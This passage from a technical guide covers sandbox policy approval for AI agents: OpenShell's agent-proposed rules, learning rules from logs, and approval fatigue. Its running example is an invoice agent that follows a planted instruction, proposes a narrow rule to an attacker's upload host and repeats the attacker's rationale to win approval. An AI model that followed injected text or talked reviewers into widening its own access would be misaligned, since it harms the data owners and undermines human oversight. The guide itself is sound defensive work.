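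Illumio, which sells software for dividing up company networks, separates suggested rules from enforced ones. In its *Introducing the Policy Advisor*, a policy starts as "recommended", becomes a "draft" once someone has reviewed and saved it, and takes effect only when "provisioned". The tool also highlights traffic that is "allowed but risky".

That last feature addresses the main danger of learning rules from logs, which is that past traffic may include an attack. If the invoice agent followed a planted instruction during its trial, the log contains the upload host as well as the finance API. A tool that turned every observed destination into a rule would give the attacker permanent access, and later uploads would appear in the log as properly allowed. An operator should add a host the agent contacted only if a tool needs it and a person can explain why.

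### OpenShell's policy advisor

OpenShell has a feature, off by default, that lets the agent itself propose the missing rule. NVIDIA's *Use Policy Advisor* describes how it works as of May 2026.

1. OpenShell refuses a request and returns the host, program, method and path, with directions for proposing a rule.
2. The agent reads the current policy and, if it wants, recent refusals.
3. It sends a proposal to an address that exists only inside the sandbox.
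4. A developer approves or rejects the proposal from outside the sandbox.
5. If the developer approves, OpenShell loads the new rule and the agent can retry the request.

The agent can't approve its own proposal, because the interface it uses has no command for that. This is the most important safeguard, since an agent that could change its own rules could remove any limit on its access.

The developer sees an identifier, the proposal's status, the agent's rationale, the program and a summary of the destination. If a planted instruction had sent the vendor tool to the upload host, the summary might look like this:

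```text
Endpoints: uploads.example:443 [L7 rest, allow POST /verify/V-208]
```

OpenShell instructs the agent to propose the narrowest rule, and this one is very narrow, but it would still allow what the attacker wants. The agent might repeat a sensible rationale from the document, such as "Send the vendor's details for verification". NVIDIA treats the rationale as supporting context and tells developers to approve only if the rule matches the access they intend to grant. That is good advice, but none of the fields shows which document the agent had read. For an agent that handles bank details, the developer should look up the tool call and its source before approving an unfamiliar host.

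A rejection can include a reason, such as a request for a narrower path, so that the agent can revise its proposal. This works well when the destination is right but the rule is too broad. If the destination is suspicious, stopping the task is better, because a manipulated agent may return with a more persuasive proposal.

OpenShell can also draft proposals from its own summaries of refused requests, without the agent's help. These drafts can't contain an attacker's argument. But if OpenShell has no samples of the requests inside a connection, it drafts a rule for the whole host and port.

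The log records the refusal, the proposal, the decision, the reloaded policy and the successful retry as separate events. An investigator who later finds an odd rule can therefore see whether an agent proposed it. This is an advantage over an approval that leaves only a changed policy file.

### Approval fatigue

All of this depends on someone reading the requests. Anthropic warns of "approval fatigue", in which people who constantly click "approve" stop paying close attention to what they approve.

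Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use of Claude Code. Commands can run inside the sandbox without a prompt, and users are notified of attempts to reach anything outside it. Anthropic didn't report how many of the remaining prompts users approved, how long they looked at them, or whether they made better decisions. Its internal users may also not be typical.

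Still, fewer prompts could plausibly help. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts in a week and two of them are dangerous. If sandboxing removes 84 harmless ones, the dangerous share rises from one in 50 to one in eight, and the developer is much more likely to stay alert. But if the sandbox's allowlist is too broad, the 84 removed prompts may include the two dangerous ones, and the prompt count would fall by the same amount.

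An operator can measure reviewers' attention more directly by occasionally adding a harmless test request that a careful reviewer should refuse. If reviewers approve most of these, their other approvals are a weak control. A reviewer's overall approval rate is harder to interpret, because a high rate may just mean that most requests were reasonable.

The design of the approval screen also affects how much access an agent gets. ShoreGuard, a separate interface for OpenShell, lets a reviewer narrow a proposed rule by editing it. According to ShoreGuard's *Approval Flow*, it also has an "Approve All" button that accepts every pending rule at once. Approving rules this way is convenient in a trial with fake data but hard to justify elsewhere.

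Repeated requests for the same host often suggest that the baseline policy needs an edit. According to NVIDIA's *What's the best way to require human approval before an AI agent* (June 2026), an approval in OpenShell survives a restart but is lost when the sandbox is rebuilt. That loss limits the damage from a careless approval. But if the operator rebuilds the invoice agent's sandbox every night, a developer may have to approve `rates.example` every day, and will soon do it without reading. It would be better to review that host properly once and add it to the policy file.

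When a request arrives overnight, the agent should leave the invoice unfinished and the proposal pending. Someone can then review the night's proposals together in the morning, along with the documents that led to them.
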